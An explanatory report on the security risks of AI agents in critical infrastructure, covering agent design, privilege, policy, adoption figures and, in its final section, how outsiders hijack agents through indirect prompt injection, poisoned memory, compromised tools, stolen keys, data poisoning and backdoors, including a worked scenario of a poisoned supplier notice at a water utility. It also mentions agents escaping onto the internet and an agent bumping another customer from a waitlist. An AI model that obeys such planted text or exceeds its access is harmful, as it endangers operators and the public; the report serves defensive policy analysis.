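# Public-safety and national-security risks of AI agents in critical infrastructure

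## What is an AI agent, and what counts as critical infrastructure?

An AI agent is software in which a generative AI model, the kind behind chatbots, uses other software to carry out tasks. A chatbot can answer a question about a broken pump, while an agent can also look up the pump's service history, order the part and book the engineer. AI agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, according to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), a guide by the Australian Signals Directorate and cyber agencies of the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK (the "Five Eyes guide", after the five countries' intelligence alliance). If an agent makes a mistake there, or an attacker takes it over, it could cut off a service people depend on, injure someone or weaken a country's defences.

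### How an agent works

The US government's working definition of an AI agent comes from *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, a public call for advice that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) issued in January 2026. CAISI evaluates AI systems and develops guidelines for their security. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's body for measurement and technical standards.

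CAISI describes an AI agent as having at least one generative model and "scaffolding", software that gives the model tools and some discretion over which actions to take. Larger systems contain several sub-agents and software to coordinate them. Some run with little or no human oversight. CAISI limited its questions to agents that can affect "external state", meaning they can make persistent changes outside themselves. This excludes ordinary chatbots and programs that retrieve and summarise documents, unless they are set up to act autonomously.

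For example, a maintenance supervisor at a water utility might type, "Pump 3 at the hill station has stopped twice this week. Find out why and arrange a repair." The scaffolding passes this request to the model, along with the utility's standing instructions and a description of each available tool. The model then produces text, which may include a plan (check the alarms, then the service history, then book someone). The text also includes a request, in a fixed format, to call one tool, in this case the alarm log, with the pump number and dates filled in. The scaffolding, not the model, opens the log through an account the utility created for this purpose, and adds the result to the text the model processes next.

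On the second pass, the model's input therefore includes the alarms, which show that both stops followed a high temperature reading at a motor bearing. The model requests the service history, which shows that the bearing is overdue for replacement. On the third pass, it calls the work-order tool, and the scaffolding creates a job for Thursday. On the last pass, it writes a short report for the supervisor, and the loop ends.

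Only the work order changed anything outside the agent. But each choice depended on all the text the model had received by then, including the tools' output, so a false entry in the service history could have led to the wrong repair. No one wrote the sequence of steps in advance, as a programmer does for a conventional script. The programmer supplies tools and the supervisor supplies a goal, and the same request next month may lead to a different series of tool calls.

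### Four degrees of authority

Operators, the organisations that run infrastructure services, can give the same model very different amounts of authority.

| Degree | What the agent may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reads only | Fetch and sort information | After a blackout, an agent at a power company collects the breaker records and puts them in order of time. |
| Advises | Recommend an action that a person carries out | A hospital's agent proposes a ward for each incoming patient, and the bed manager arranges the moves. |
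| Acts after approval | Prepare an action and execute it once a person agrees | A water utility's agent drafts tomorrow's pumping schedule and loads it when the shift operator approves. |
| Acts alone | Execute actions within a set range without asking | A phone company's agent reroutes calls around a failed link at night, and engineers learn of it in the morning. |

The first two degrees lie at the edge of CAISI's definition, or just outside it, because a person makes any lasting change. They still matter for safety because bad advice can reach the ward through the bed manager, and an agent that only advises may need just one more tool to start acting. A single agent can also have different degrees for different actions. The maintenance agent above, for example, books repairs on its own but cannot start or stop the pump.

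### Privilege, and what security protects

An agent's technical ability to act is separate from its operator's instructions. Security engineers call this ability "privilege", meaning the access that a system grants to a person, program or agent, such as permission to read a file, alter a record or send a command. Suppose the utility instructs its agent only to advise on pumping schedules, but runs it under an account that can load them. The agent then has the privilege to load a schedule on its own, and only its instructions prevent it from doing so.

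The principle of least privilege is to grant only the access that a task needs. For the pump repair, that would mean letting the agent read one station's alarms and service records and create a work order, preferably with access that ends when the job closes. The principle is much older than AI agents, and CAISI lists it among the established practices that organisations now apply to them.

Such limits are conventionally said to protect confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means that only authorised people and programs can see information. Integrity means that nobody alters or destroys it improperly. Availability means that the information and the systems that hold it work when authorised users need them. In a hospital, a leaked patient file breaches confidentiality, a changed dose in a prescription breaches integrity, and a records system that will not open during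 surgery is a failure of availability. These categories were developed for information and do not include injury, which is a gap once software controls machinery.

### Which systems count as critical

Critical infrastructure is a legal category as well as a description. The US Congress defined it in the Patriot Act of 2001 as systems and assets, physical or virtual, so vital that their loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, or public health or safety. A presidential directive of 2013 set out sixteen sectors:

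- chemicals, critical manufacturing, and the defence industrial base
- energy, dams, and nuclear reactors, materials and waste
- water and wastewater, food and agriculture, and healthcare and public health
- communications, information technology, financial services, and transportation
- emergency services, government facilities, and commercial facilities

Many owners of these systems are private companies. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps owners protect their systems.

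The European Union's Critical Entities Resilience Directive of 2022 covers eleven sectors: energy, transport, banking, financial market infrastructure, health, drinking water, waste water, digital infrastructure, public administration, space and food. Unlike the American list, it has a separate sector for space but none for dams or the defence industry, and it leaves national security and defence to the member states. It also requires each government to identify the organisations it considers critical. The American sectors are looser and include stadiums as well as nuclear plants.

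A sector label is therefore at best a rough guide to danger. The risk to the public depends far more on what the system does and how long people can manage without it. For example, a water company might use one agent to send bills and another to set the chlorine dose. Both work in critical infrastructure, but only a dosing error could make people ill.

Public-safety systems can tolerate only very short outages. Police, fire and ambulance services use them to take emergency calls, send out crews and stay in contact with those crews. An hour's outage, which a bank may be able to make up for by the evening, can lead to deaths at a dispatch centre.

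US law treats national-security systems as a separate class. The term covers government information systems, including those that contractors run, used for intelligence, military command, weapons or classified information. It generally excludes systems for routine administration, such as payroll. Hostile states are likely attackers, and secrecy keeps outsiders from learning much about failures. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, also helps to secure these systems. It answers to the Secretary of War, the administration's title for the defence secretary, while CISA answers to the Secretary of Homeland Security. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a June executive order, reflects this division by assigning work on advanced models to both secretaries through those agencies. National-security systems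 can still depend on civilian infrastructure. An air base full of classified systems, for example, may buy its electricity from a civilian utility.

### From the control room to the pump

Infrastructure companies use two kinds of computing. Information technology (IT) handles information, such as email, bills, staff records, and maintenance plans. Operational technology (OT) consists of the computers and controllers that monitor or move physical equipment.

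When an operator in a water utility's control room clicks to stop a pump, the screen passes the command to a supervisory server, which tracks the current state of every site. The server sends a message by cable or radio to a programmable logic controller (PLC) at the pumping station. The PLC is a small, rugged computer that reads the sensors, runs its program and sets its outputs many times a second. When the command arrives, it switches off one output, which opens a relay and cuts power to the motor. A flow meter registers the drop, and the new reading travels back to the screen. The path is much the same in an electrical substation, except that the last step energises a coil that trips a circuit breaker.

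An agent could join this path in several places. If it can only read a copy of the sensor data on the office network, it cannot operate any equipment. If it has an operator's access to the supervisory server, it can send any command an operator can. With access to the engineering workstation, which staff use to load new programs into the controllers, it could go further and change how the pump responds to every later command. Some older industrial protocols increase the risk because a controller that uses them will carry out any well-formed command without checking who sent it.

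A problem in a company's IT systems can stop a physical service even when the controllers are unaffected. In 2021, criminals infected Colonial Pipeline's business computers with ransomware, and the company shut down its US fuel pipeline for several days.

The two kinds of computing differ most in how they recover. If an agent deletes a utility's billing records, staff can load last night's backup and re-enter a day's work, though no backup can make stolen records secret again. Staff can also restore a controller's program from a backup, but that won't repair a pump that has run dry and seized, or help people who have already drunk contaminated water. In a 2007 demonstration, engineers at Idaho National Laboratory opened and reclosed a large diesel generator's breakers. These are routine operations, but doing them out of step with the grid created forces that wrecked the machine within minutes.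 Replacing a large piece of grid equipment, such as a transformer, can take more than a year.

Many physical actions are easy to reverse. Someone who opens the wrong breaker can often close it again, and a pump that stops for ten minutes may cause no problems if the tank downstream holds hours of supply. Whether anyone can undo an agent's action before it causes harm therefore matters more than whether the action is physical. CAISI asked how far operators can already roll back an agent's unwanted actions.

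### "Super intelligence" in US documents

Since the autumn of 2026, US federal documents have often used "super intelligence", or SI, where earlier ones had "AI". The change comes from Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), which President Trump signed on 29 September. It directs executive agencies to use the new term in correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents. The technology and its legal definition remain the same, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026).

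The definition comes from a 2021 statute and covers any machine-based system that, for objectives people have set, can make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments. It therefore includes many systems that are not agents, such as a program that forecasts tomorrow's demand for water. *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein (2026), explains that the order does not change the wording of existing statutes, regulations or contracts. The order gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose a new legal definition, but only Congress can put one into the statute.

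Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, points out that "superintelligence" elsewhere typically means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. The two senses are easy to confuse. On 13 November 2026, all flights in the United States were at a standstill after a reported telecommunications failure. Before officials knew the cause, a reporter asked the Homeland Security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, about a possible AI error. "We call it 'SI' around here, remember," Mullin replied, and added that nothing could be ruled out, as Hendrix (2026) recounts in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?* Anyone who took "SI" in its usual sense might have concluded that the government suspected a superhuman machine of grounding the flights.

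The order also renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) traces the office back to the AI Safety Institute, so it appears in the literature under three names. The term "AI" also remains in use elsewhere. Giella found that half of the twelve projects listed in an Energy Department announcement about "Super Intelligence for science" had "AI" in their names. California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep the old term. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, expects Congress to keep it as well and to reserve "SI" for models at or near superintelligence. If he is right, "SI" will refer to any AI in agency guidance but only to models that are close to superhuman or beyond in congressional bills.

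## Why do governments treat these agents as a security concern?

### How far agents have entered civil infrastructure

The Five Eyes guide says agents are spreading through critical infrastructure but doesn't give a figure for adoption. In a Deloitte survey of utilities, 38% were piloting or deploying agentic AI, compared with 68% for generative AI and 100% for traditional AI, according to T&D World's *Deloitte: Utilities Increasing AI, Geospatial Investments to Strengthen Grid Resilience*. A pilot can involve only a few engineers testing a product, so the 38% is better read as an upper limit on the share of these utilities that rely on agents than as an estimate of it.

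S&P Global's survey of energy and utility companies found faster adoption. In it, 27% called agentic AI "fully integrated" across the organisation, and the companies expected that share to reach 38% within a year. These answers are hard to take at face value because only 23% said the same of pattern recognition, a much older technology. Respondents probably counted any product that a vendor calls "agentic". A contributor to Energy Central, a website for the power industry, was disappointed by a big utility conference in early 2026 and described utilities' own use of AI as a patchwork of isolated pilots. That is one person's impression, but it fits what named companies report better than the survey does.

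Most of the reported uses are advisory. According to L.E.K. Consulting's *AI Breaks Out*, 62% of utilities use AI to forecast demand, 53% to monitor equipment and predict maintenance needs, and 48% for customer service. Canary Media's *These AI tools could help get clean power onto the grid faster* reports that PJM, a US regional grid operator, and the utility Duke Energy use AI to speed up parts of the process for connecting new power plants. Rod Walton's *Machine Learning Curves* (2026) reports that ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, is working with MIT on machine learning for similar planning.

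New York may soon have better evidence of how utilities use AI. On 17 September 2026 the state's utility regulator, the Public Service Commission, ordered electric, gas and water companies to list every use of AI in their operations within 60 days. The commission worried that fabricated outputs, misconfiguration and cyberattacks could affect the safety and reliability of the state's infrastructure, according to Robert Walton (2026) in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*. Consolidated Edison, which serves New York City, told Walton that it uses AI for customer service, mapping, inspections and early detection of faulty equipment. The New York Power Authority has analysed drone images to manage vegetation. Utilities also use AI to model outages, according to King (2026) in *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI*. As described, none of these uses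 involves software opening a breaker or a valve, and many may not involve agents. The commission's definition of AI is as broad as the federal one, so the inventories will help only if utilities specify what each system can do.

Healthcare offers the clearest civil example of an agent that acts. In HSToday's *Agentic AI Expands Critical Infrastructure Attack Surface Beyond Governance*, Jennifer Ewbank, a former deputy director of the CIA, writes that Amazon has opened its Health AI agent to more than 200 million Prime members. The agent interprets laboratory results, manages appointments and supports prescriptions without involving a clinician in every routine exchange. Managing an appointment changes a record outside the agent, while "supporting" a prescription could mean anything from drafting a reminder to arranging a refill. Ewbank also says AI now handles patient routing, medication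 management and energy distribution, but she names no hospital or grid operator that uses it for these tasks.

Agents may gain more authority. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that the US Energy Department is funding tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time. For now, there is decent evidence that utilities are trying agents, but very little that agents run their equipment.

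### The official case

In its January 2026 request, CAISI set aside the flaws that agents share with other software, such as a faulty login check. It asked about risks that come from having a machine-learning model inside the system, and divided them into three classes:

- **Adversarial data.** Someone feeds the model harmful material, either during training, which is called data poisoning, or while the agent is working. A common method is indirect prompt injection, which hides instructions in an email, web page or other text that the agent reads.
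- **Planted backdoors.** Someone deliberately builds hidden behaviour into the model. It might, for instance, approve any invoice that contains a certain phrase.
- **Harmful behaviour by uncompromised models.** Nobody has tampered with anything, but the model pursues its goal in a damaging way. In an Australian case that GovTech Review described in *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026), an assistant booking gym classes for its user removed another customer from a waiting list.

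CAISI also mentions catastrophic harm to public safety, a phrase it uses only for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons or comparable threats. It says separately that insecure agents "may pose future risks" to critical infrastructure. Before raising either risk, CAISI makes the economic argument that insecure agents are less reliable and less useful, so fewer organisations will adopt them and American competitiveness will suffer. The request shows that officials consider serious harm possible, but it does not report that any has happened.

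CAISI told commenters not to send feedback on the use of agents to carry out cyberattacks, which NIST covers in separate guidance for AI developers. This division makes some practical sense because a utility can change how its own agent is designed but has no control over the design of a criminal's. The Department of Homeland Security set a broader scope in its November 2024 framework on AI for all sixteen critical infrastructure sectors. The framework gives responsibilities to five groups, including AI developers and infrastructure operators, and sorts the dangers into three categories, which overlap with CAISI's classes.

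| Homeland Security category | Treatment in CAISI's request | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks using AI | Excluded | A criminal's agent searches a water company's network for a way in. |
| Attacks on AI systems | Adversarial data and planted backdoors | A forged service bulletin leads a utility's agent to order the wrong part. |
| Failures of design or implementation | Included if the model's behaviour causes the harm | An agent with orders to cut overtime cancels safety inspections. |

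Neither list indicates how likely each danger is. In December 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Department of Homeland Security's guidance for assessing AI risks in each sector did not fully address both the probability of attacks and the harm they could do. Ewbank writes that the department agreed to fix this.

More than 930 organisations and individuals answered CAISI's request, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026), in *Securing AI Agent Systems*, put the number of substantive comments at a little over 80. CAISI's official account, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (NIST AI 800-5; Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), reports wide agreement that agents bring new security threats, that these threats hold back adoption, and that established cybersecurity principles remain relevant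 but need adapting. Commenters wanted the government to give guidance on implementation, help organisations share information and promote standards.

This agreement among commenters is weaker evidence than a count of incidents. Many of them sell models, agents or security products, and a company that sells protection against a new threat has a reason to call it new. But some commenters had a reason to say the threat was not new. TechNet, a technology trade group, warned against early and prescriptive rules, which are easier to resist if existing practice already covers the problem. It still told CAISI that agents introduce distinct security challenges.

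### Which dangers concern the public?

A company that loses its own money through a badly designed agent has a management problem, and governments need some further reason to get involved. Officials and commenters have offered several reasons, some stronger than others.

The most obvious reason is that agents could physically harm people who never chose to deal with them. Households cannot inspect their water company's software, and most cannot switch to another supplier. If they fall ill, the company may bear only part of the cost, so it has too little incentive to prevent the illness. CIO Dive pointed out that giving poorly secured agents wide latitude could be especially dangerous on networks that control industrial machinery. This reasoning is sound, but how much it matters depends on whether an agent can reach the machinery or influence someone who can, and the adoption figures include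 few confirmed cases of agents reaching it directly. The concern already carries more weight in healthcare, where an agent can hurt a patient by misreading a blood test, without access to any machinery.

Sectors also depend on one another, which makes an agent's failure more harmful but no more likely. During the Texas freeze of February 2021, power cuts shut down natural gas facilities, which left power stations with less fuel, and many water systems lost pressure. No AI agent was involved. The Five Eyes guide warns that agents can cause cascading failures on a smaller scale, in which an error in one component spreads through a system of connected agents. If such an error did black out a district, the damage would spread to pumps and hospitals as it would in any other blackout.

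Hostile states are known to target infrastructure. In December 2015 hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and US prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. In February 2024 US agencies warned that Chinese state hackers had broken into American energy, water, transport and communications networks, apparently to prepare for disrupting them in a crisis. Both groups used conventional methods such as stolen passwords, but AI agents could give them another route. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2026), a Washington think tank, told CAISI that prompt injection needs no access to government systems, because a malicious instruction in an outside document or email is enough. It likened the technique to "reflexive control", the Soviet practice of feeding opponents information that leads them to make the choice you want. States can also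 attack with agents of their own.

When an AI agent acts quickly, people lose the chance to catch a choice that nobody foresaw, because the agent chooses its steps as it goes. Protective relays on the grid also act without human review, opening circuit breakers within a fraction of a second of a fault, but engineers accept this because they wrote and tested the rule in advance. If an agent makes one change a minute and a supervisor needs five minutes to check each one, the agent makes 480 changes in an eight-hour shift and the supervisor can check 96. The operator must then slow the agent down, check only a sample or accept its changes unchecked.

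How far an operator can trust an agent depends on its error rate. According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, Princeton researchers told CAISI that critical infrastructure needs reliability of 99.9% to 99.999%, and contrasted this with the reliability of today's agents. If reliability is measured per action, an agent that makes a change every minute, day and night, would make more than one error a day at 99.9% and about one every ten weeks at 99.999%.

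Operators can choose to slow an agent down by holding important actions for approval, but faster attacks make that choice harder. Ewbank reports that the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton found intruders in 2025 took under 30 minutes on average to begin moving through a victim's network. A defence that waits for a person's approval may come too late, so operators are tempted to let defensive agents act alone.

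Insecurity could also slow adoption. *Agent Security RFI*, a comment to CAISI from the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, predicts that without mature security frameworks, either excessive caution will stall adoption or adoption will continue unchecked until a serious breach forces a disruptive correction. Stalled adoption is mainly an economic loss. It harms public safety only if agents would have made services safer. That is possible, and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (2026), a trade group, argues that well-designed agents could help fix chronic cybersecurity weaknesses. But the Five Eyes agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and to consider whether they could drop a repetitive task instead of automating it. A utility that follows this advice will deliberately adopt agents slowly.

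The greater worry for public safety is that operators will deploy AI without enough caution. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) cites an expert who said that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read or done, or why. The article reports that this inability limits wider deployment, which is reassuring as long as utilities keep treating it as a reason to wait.

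### Fifty utilities, one model

If many operators build their agents on the same model, a single flaw could affect all of them. This matters even when the shared model is at least as reliable as the alternatives, as a simple calculation shows.

Suppose 50 utilities each have a 1% chance per year of a serious failure caused by an agent. If the failures are independent, as they might be if every utility used a different model, the chance that ten or more utilities fail in the same year is about 7 in 100 billion. There are about 10.3 billion ways to pick ten utilities out of 50, and the chance that only those ten fail is 0.01¹⁰ × 0.99⁴⁰, or about 6.7 × 10⁻²¹. Multiplying the two gives 6.9 × 10⁻¹¹, and adding the chances of eleven or more failures gives the total. If all 50 utilities instead use the same model, and every failure comes from one shared flaw that comes to light in one year out of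 100, each utility still has a 1% chance of failing, but the chance that ten or more fail in the same year is also 1%, because all 50 fail together.

| | Independent failures | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures per year | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance that at least one utility fails in a year | About 40% | 1% |
| Chance that ten or more fail in a year | About 7 in 100 billion | 1% |

An individual utility's risk is the same under either arrangement, but the choice matters to the country because utilities rely on each other to recover. After a storm, for example, they lend each other crews and equipment, which works when one company needs help and 49 others do not. A regulator who looks at utilities one at a time, or at the average number of failures, will miss this difference between the arrangements.

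Even a small shared risk makes widespread failure much more likely. If one-tenth of each utility's risk comes from the common flaw and the rest is its own, all 50 fail together about once in a thousand years. That is about 14 million times as likely as ten or more failures would be if the utilities' risks were fully independent.

The 1% is invented, and the calculation leaves out a lot. Utilities that share an AI model may give it different tools and privileges, so a flaw that is disastrous at one may be harmless at another. They may also run into the flaw on different days, so the rest can learn from the first failure. A large supplier may have better security than 50 small ones, which would lower the 1%, and it can fix a flaw once for everybody. But failures at separate utilities are never fully independent, because the utilities share weather, suppliers and often a grid. The calculation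 also treats every failure as equally bad and assumes that no one can fall back on manual operation.

Shared software has already failed in this way without any agent involved. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled flights, hospitals postponed operations, and some emergency call centres had trouble. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within an hour and a half, but staff had to repair many machines by hand.

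It is unclear whether infrastructure agents are converging on a few models. Wallsten and Oh Lam conclude that no layer of the agent industry is yet concentrated enough for one firm to dictate the standards. But they were studying competition, and they based this conclusion on the variety of companies that wrote to CAISI. Even if the industry has dozens of firms, most utilities' agents could run on the same two or three models. Regulators could find out by asking each utility which model its agents use.

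### Is this ordinary cybersecurity?

Some security specialists think that claims about AI risk go far beyond the evidence. Johnson (2026), in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, gathered their views in September, after several incidents in which AI companies' agents hacked their way onto the open internet. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne took the incidents seriously but called the idea that AI will hack, and so control, everything magical thinking. Matt Tait, formerly of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, argued that the most capable models cannot escape and run elsewhere because they need what are in effect supercomputers. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, dismissed a warning from Anthropic's chief executive that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months.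 The warning included no explanation of how the swarm would survive or escape the police.

These are good arguments against runaway AI, but they barely apply to agents that operators install themselves. A hijacked agent at a water company doesn't need to copy itself to another computer because it already runs where the attacker wants it, under an account the company created.

Matt Hartman, formerly a senior official at CISA, told Johnson that companies can monitor what agents do, restrict their permissions and look for abnormal behaviour. This reduces capability and speed somewhat, as security measures usually do. Government agencies largely share his view. In the Five Eyes guide, they describe AI systems as fundamentally IT systems and recommend managing them within existing security frameworks. According to CyberScoop's *US government, allies publish guidance on how to safely deploy AI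 agents*, their central message was that agents do not require an entirely new discipline. Wallsten and Oh Lam found that extending existing rules was also the most common position among commenters.

Established controls mainly guard against unauthorized access, but an agent can cause harm while using only the access it was given. Security software looks for signs such as an engineer's account logging in from abroad at three in the morning, which may mean that an intruder has stolen the password. A utility's maintenance agent that has been misled by a false entry in a service history shows no such signs. It logs in from its usual server, under its own account, and uses a tool it is allowed to use, so it passes every permission check even as it orders work on the wrong pump. Least privilege still helps, because the agent cannot stop the pump, but a list of permissions cannot distinguish a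 wrong work order from a right one.

BSA, a software trade group, told CAISI that fixed rules suit agents poorly because agents switch between tools and do not always respond to the same input in the same way, and that attackers can exploit the information agents retain over time. In their comments, Anthropic and Microsoft both said that federal definitions of a security incident do not fit cases in which an authorised agent causes harm. *Assessing Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence* (Mackoul, 2026), a post for the Computing Community Consortium, which represents US computing researchers, describes agent security as in many ways fundamentally different from earlier cybersecurity. The Five Eyes agencies acknowledge that security tools for agents have gaps, that the relevant standards are immature, and that oversight methods designed for people do not always work for agents.

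The two sides disagree less than their language suggests, since both want narrow permissions and close monitoring. They differ over how much danger remains once those measures are in place, which depends heavily on what the agent is allowed to do. Hartman's controls are probably enough for an agent that only sorts alarms, but an agent allowed to change a chemical dose can do harm without exceeding its permissions.

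Even if all this were ordinary cybersecurity, governments couldn't necessarily leave it alone. Established controls protect only the organisations that use them. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, most of them small, and many have little money or staff for security. Some of the specialists who spoke to Johnson also criticised the lack of federal oversight of AI companies. Although their objection is a strong argument against treating agents as an unprecedented menace, it does little to show that governments shouldn't treat them as a public concern.

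## How could an outsider turn an operator's own agent against it?

An outsider can hijack an agent by putting instructions into something it reads, without breaking into the operator's network. A false entry in a pump's service history may be a typing error, but anyone who can write in that history could also plant one deliberately and try to cause more harm than an unnecessary repair.

### Why models confuse instructions with data

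A language model processes its instructions, the user's request and the tools' output as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Markers show where each part begins, and developers train the model to give the operator's text priority. But the markers are tokens too, and the priority is only a learned tendency. It can fail, especially on wording unlike the training examples, and the model then follows an instruction in a supplier's email as if it came from the operator.

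CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025, treats agent hijacking as a new form of an old security problem. In an earlier form, attackers typed database commands into web forms, and badly written websites ran them. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the user's data to the database separately, so that the database never executes the data. This solution is hard to apply to agents, because operators want the data an agent reads to influence what it does. An agent should change its plan when a genuine bulletin includes an instruction to replace a bearing before restarting a pump, but a forged bulletin can use the same words and arrive by the same route.

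Experts doubt that anyone can fix prompt injection completely. Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* that prevention is impossible in the general case, although developers are getting much better at blocking specific attacks. OpenAI has admitted that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder, and Google wrote in *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* that it expects no single defence to solve it. One of Schneier's readers objected that nobody has proved prevention impossible, and that a model with a different architecture might keep trusted and untrusted text apart. The reader may be right, but operators have to choose among the models that exist now.

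In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker doesn't have to communicate with the agent's user. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and one of the messages is a fake marketing email with hidden instructions. If the attack works, the assistant marks a message about a contract deadline as read, leaves it out of the summary and presents the rest as usual, so the user has no reason to suspect anything.

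An attacker needs to control only one piece of text that the agent will read, and doesn't need to choose a victim. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the Claude Fable 5.1 model points out that the same email can go to a thousand inboxes and hijack any susceptible agent that summarises it.

### Other ways in

Hidden text is one way to create a confused deputy, a trusted program that uses its broad access on behalf of someone who lacks that access. An ordinary request can also do this. In an example from the Five Eyes guide, an agent that installs security patches can write to any file on the company's devices. A malicious insider outside the privileged IT group can still send the agent requests, and asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, because the system checks what the agent is allowed to do but not who made the request.

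An attacker who steals an agent's identity doesn't need to influence the model. Agents identify themselves to other software with secret keys or tokens, and anyone who holds the key can send commands in the agent's name. Keys are easier to steal if the organisation never changes them, shares them among several agents or stores them carelessly. Monitoring software may miss the theft because the commands come from an account it treats as normal. If agents don't check who sent a message, an attacker with access to their communications may be able to forge one without a key.

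Agents also depend on tools from other companies. To exploit this, an attacker must either compromise a tool the agent already uses or publish a malicious one under a similar name and get the agent to select it. According to the guide, agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often. A tool can also return any text to the model, so a compromised weather service could deliver a prompt injection along with the forecast. Some tools download new software while they run, so an inspection at installation may not cover the code that runs a month later.

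An attacker can act much earlier, while a developer is still training the model. This attack, called data poisoning, requires a way to get harmful material into the training data, perhaps through public web pages or the maintenance records that a utility uses to adapt a model to its equipment. The attacker cannot be sure that the poisoning will survive the rest of the training or affect the intended victim.

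A planted backdoor gives the attacker more control but requires more access. The attacker must deliberately influence the model's training or alter its files before the operator installs them. An insider at the developer could do this, as could someone who publishes a modified version of a free model. The attacker must also get the trigger to the agent later, for example in an invoice. *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* (Hayum, Egan and Withers, 2026) describes a hardware version, in which an adversary uses a hidden channel to pass information to an agent that manages critical infrastructure. Poisoning and backdoors are serious possibilities for a state with time and money, but a malicious email is far cheaper for most outsiders.

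### The procurement agent

The Five Eyes guide combines several of these weaknesses in a hypothetical scenario about an agent that approves purchases and writes to vendors.

1. To avoid delays, the organisation gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. It reviews these permissions only once, when it deploys the agent.
2. Over time, other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's outputs without checking them.
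3. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, which the organisation had considered low-risk.
4. Through that tool, the attacker gains the use of all the agent's privileges. With carefully worded requests, they change contracts and approve payments, which an ordinary user could not do. No alarm goes off.
5. The logs record each action under the agent's own trusted identity, so they look legitimate and the organisation takes longer to notice.

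The organisation had judged the currency converter by what it could do itself, when it should have considered what the converter could make the agent do. The converter had no access to contracts, but the agent did, and the converter's output went into the same sequence of tokens as the agent's instructions. The guide does not specify whether the attacker injected text or used a more conventional flaw, but the outcome would be the same. If the agent had only been able to read contracts, the same break-in could have leaked them but not changed them.

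The loss in this scenario is financial, but the same pattern could affect machinery if the agent worked closer to it.

### A poisoned notice at a water utility

Suppose a water utility's maintenance agent reads notices from suppliers, opens work orders and can start the remote-access tool that engineers use to work on a pumping station's computers. An attacker takes over the mailbox of a pump parts supplier and sends its customers a notice that looks routine but has instructions for AI agents hidden in the text.

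If the agent follows an attacker's instructions in a supplier's emailed notice about a pump, it might open a work order that tells a technician to change a setting. The utility's scheduling agent may then read the work order and pass the error on. The first agent might also save a false statement about the pump in its memory and load it again a month later, after someone has deleted the email. Hayum and colleagues point out that any storage an agent writes to and later reads can preserve an attack in this way. The supplier's other customers have received the same notice.

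Tests suggest that attacks through an agent's memory deserve attention. In *AutoRedClaw* (2026), researchers planted instructions in a file that OpenClaw, an open-source agent, keeps between sessions. Depending on the model, the agent then took the attacker's action in 60% to 97% of cases. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, did so in 13% of cases when the instructions were in its equivalent file. An attacker would first have to get the instructions into the file, and these figures don't measure how hard that is.

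The evidence on how attacks spread between agents is more theoretical. Hayum and colleagues cite a simulation in which a malicious input spread from one agent's memory to all one million agents in 27 to 31 rounds of paired conversations. Real networks are less uniform and can be much smaller; a utility might have only four agents.

For the notice to affect equipment directly, all of these conditions must hold:

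1. The notice gets past the mail filter, and the agent reads it.
2. The model follows the hidden instructions, and no other software blocks the resulting action.
3. The agent can open a remote session without a person's approval.
4. The session leads to the supervisory server or an engineering workstation, and allows commands as well as viewing.
5. The attacker knows enough about the station to choose a command that does harm.
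6. Neither the plant's own protections nor its staff prevent the harm in time.

The six conditions are not independent. A utility that gives its agent an engineer's login to save trouble, for example, may remove the approval step and the limit on commands at once. If the conditions were independent and each held at half of all utilities, one utility in 64 would meet all six. A utility can close this path by never connecting the agent to the remote-access tool, however badly the model behaves.

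The false work order avoids much of this chain. The attacker needs no remote session, only a technician who carries out a plausible instruction from a system that is usually right. It works even if the agent has no access to operational technology. But it is slower and affects one site at a time, and an experienced technician may well notice something odd.

### How often hijacking succeeds in tests

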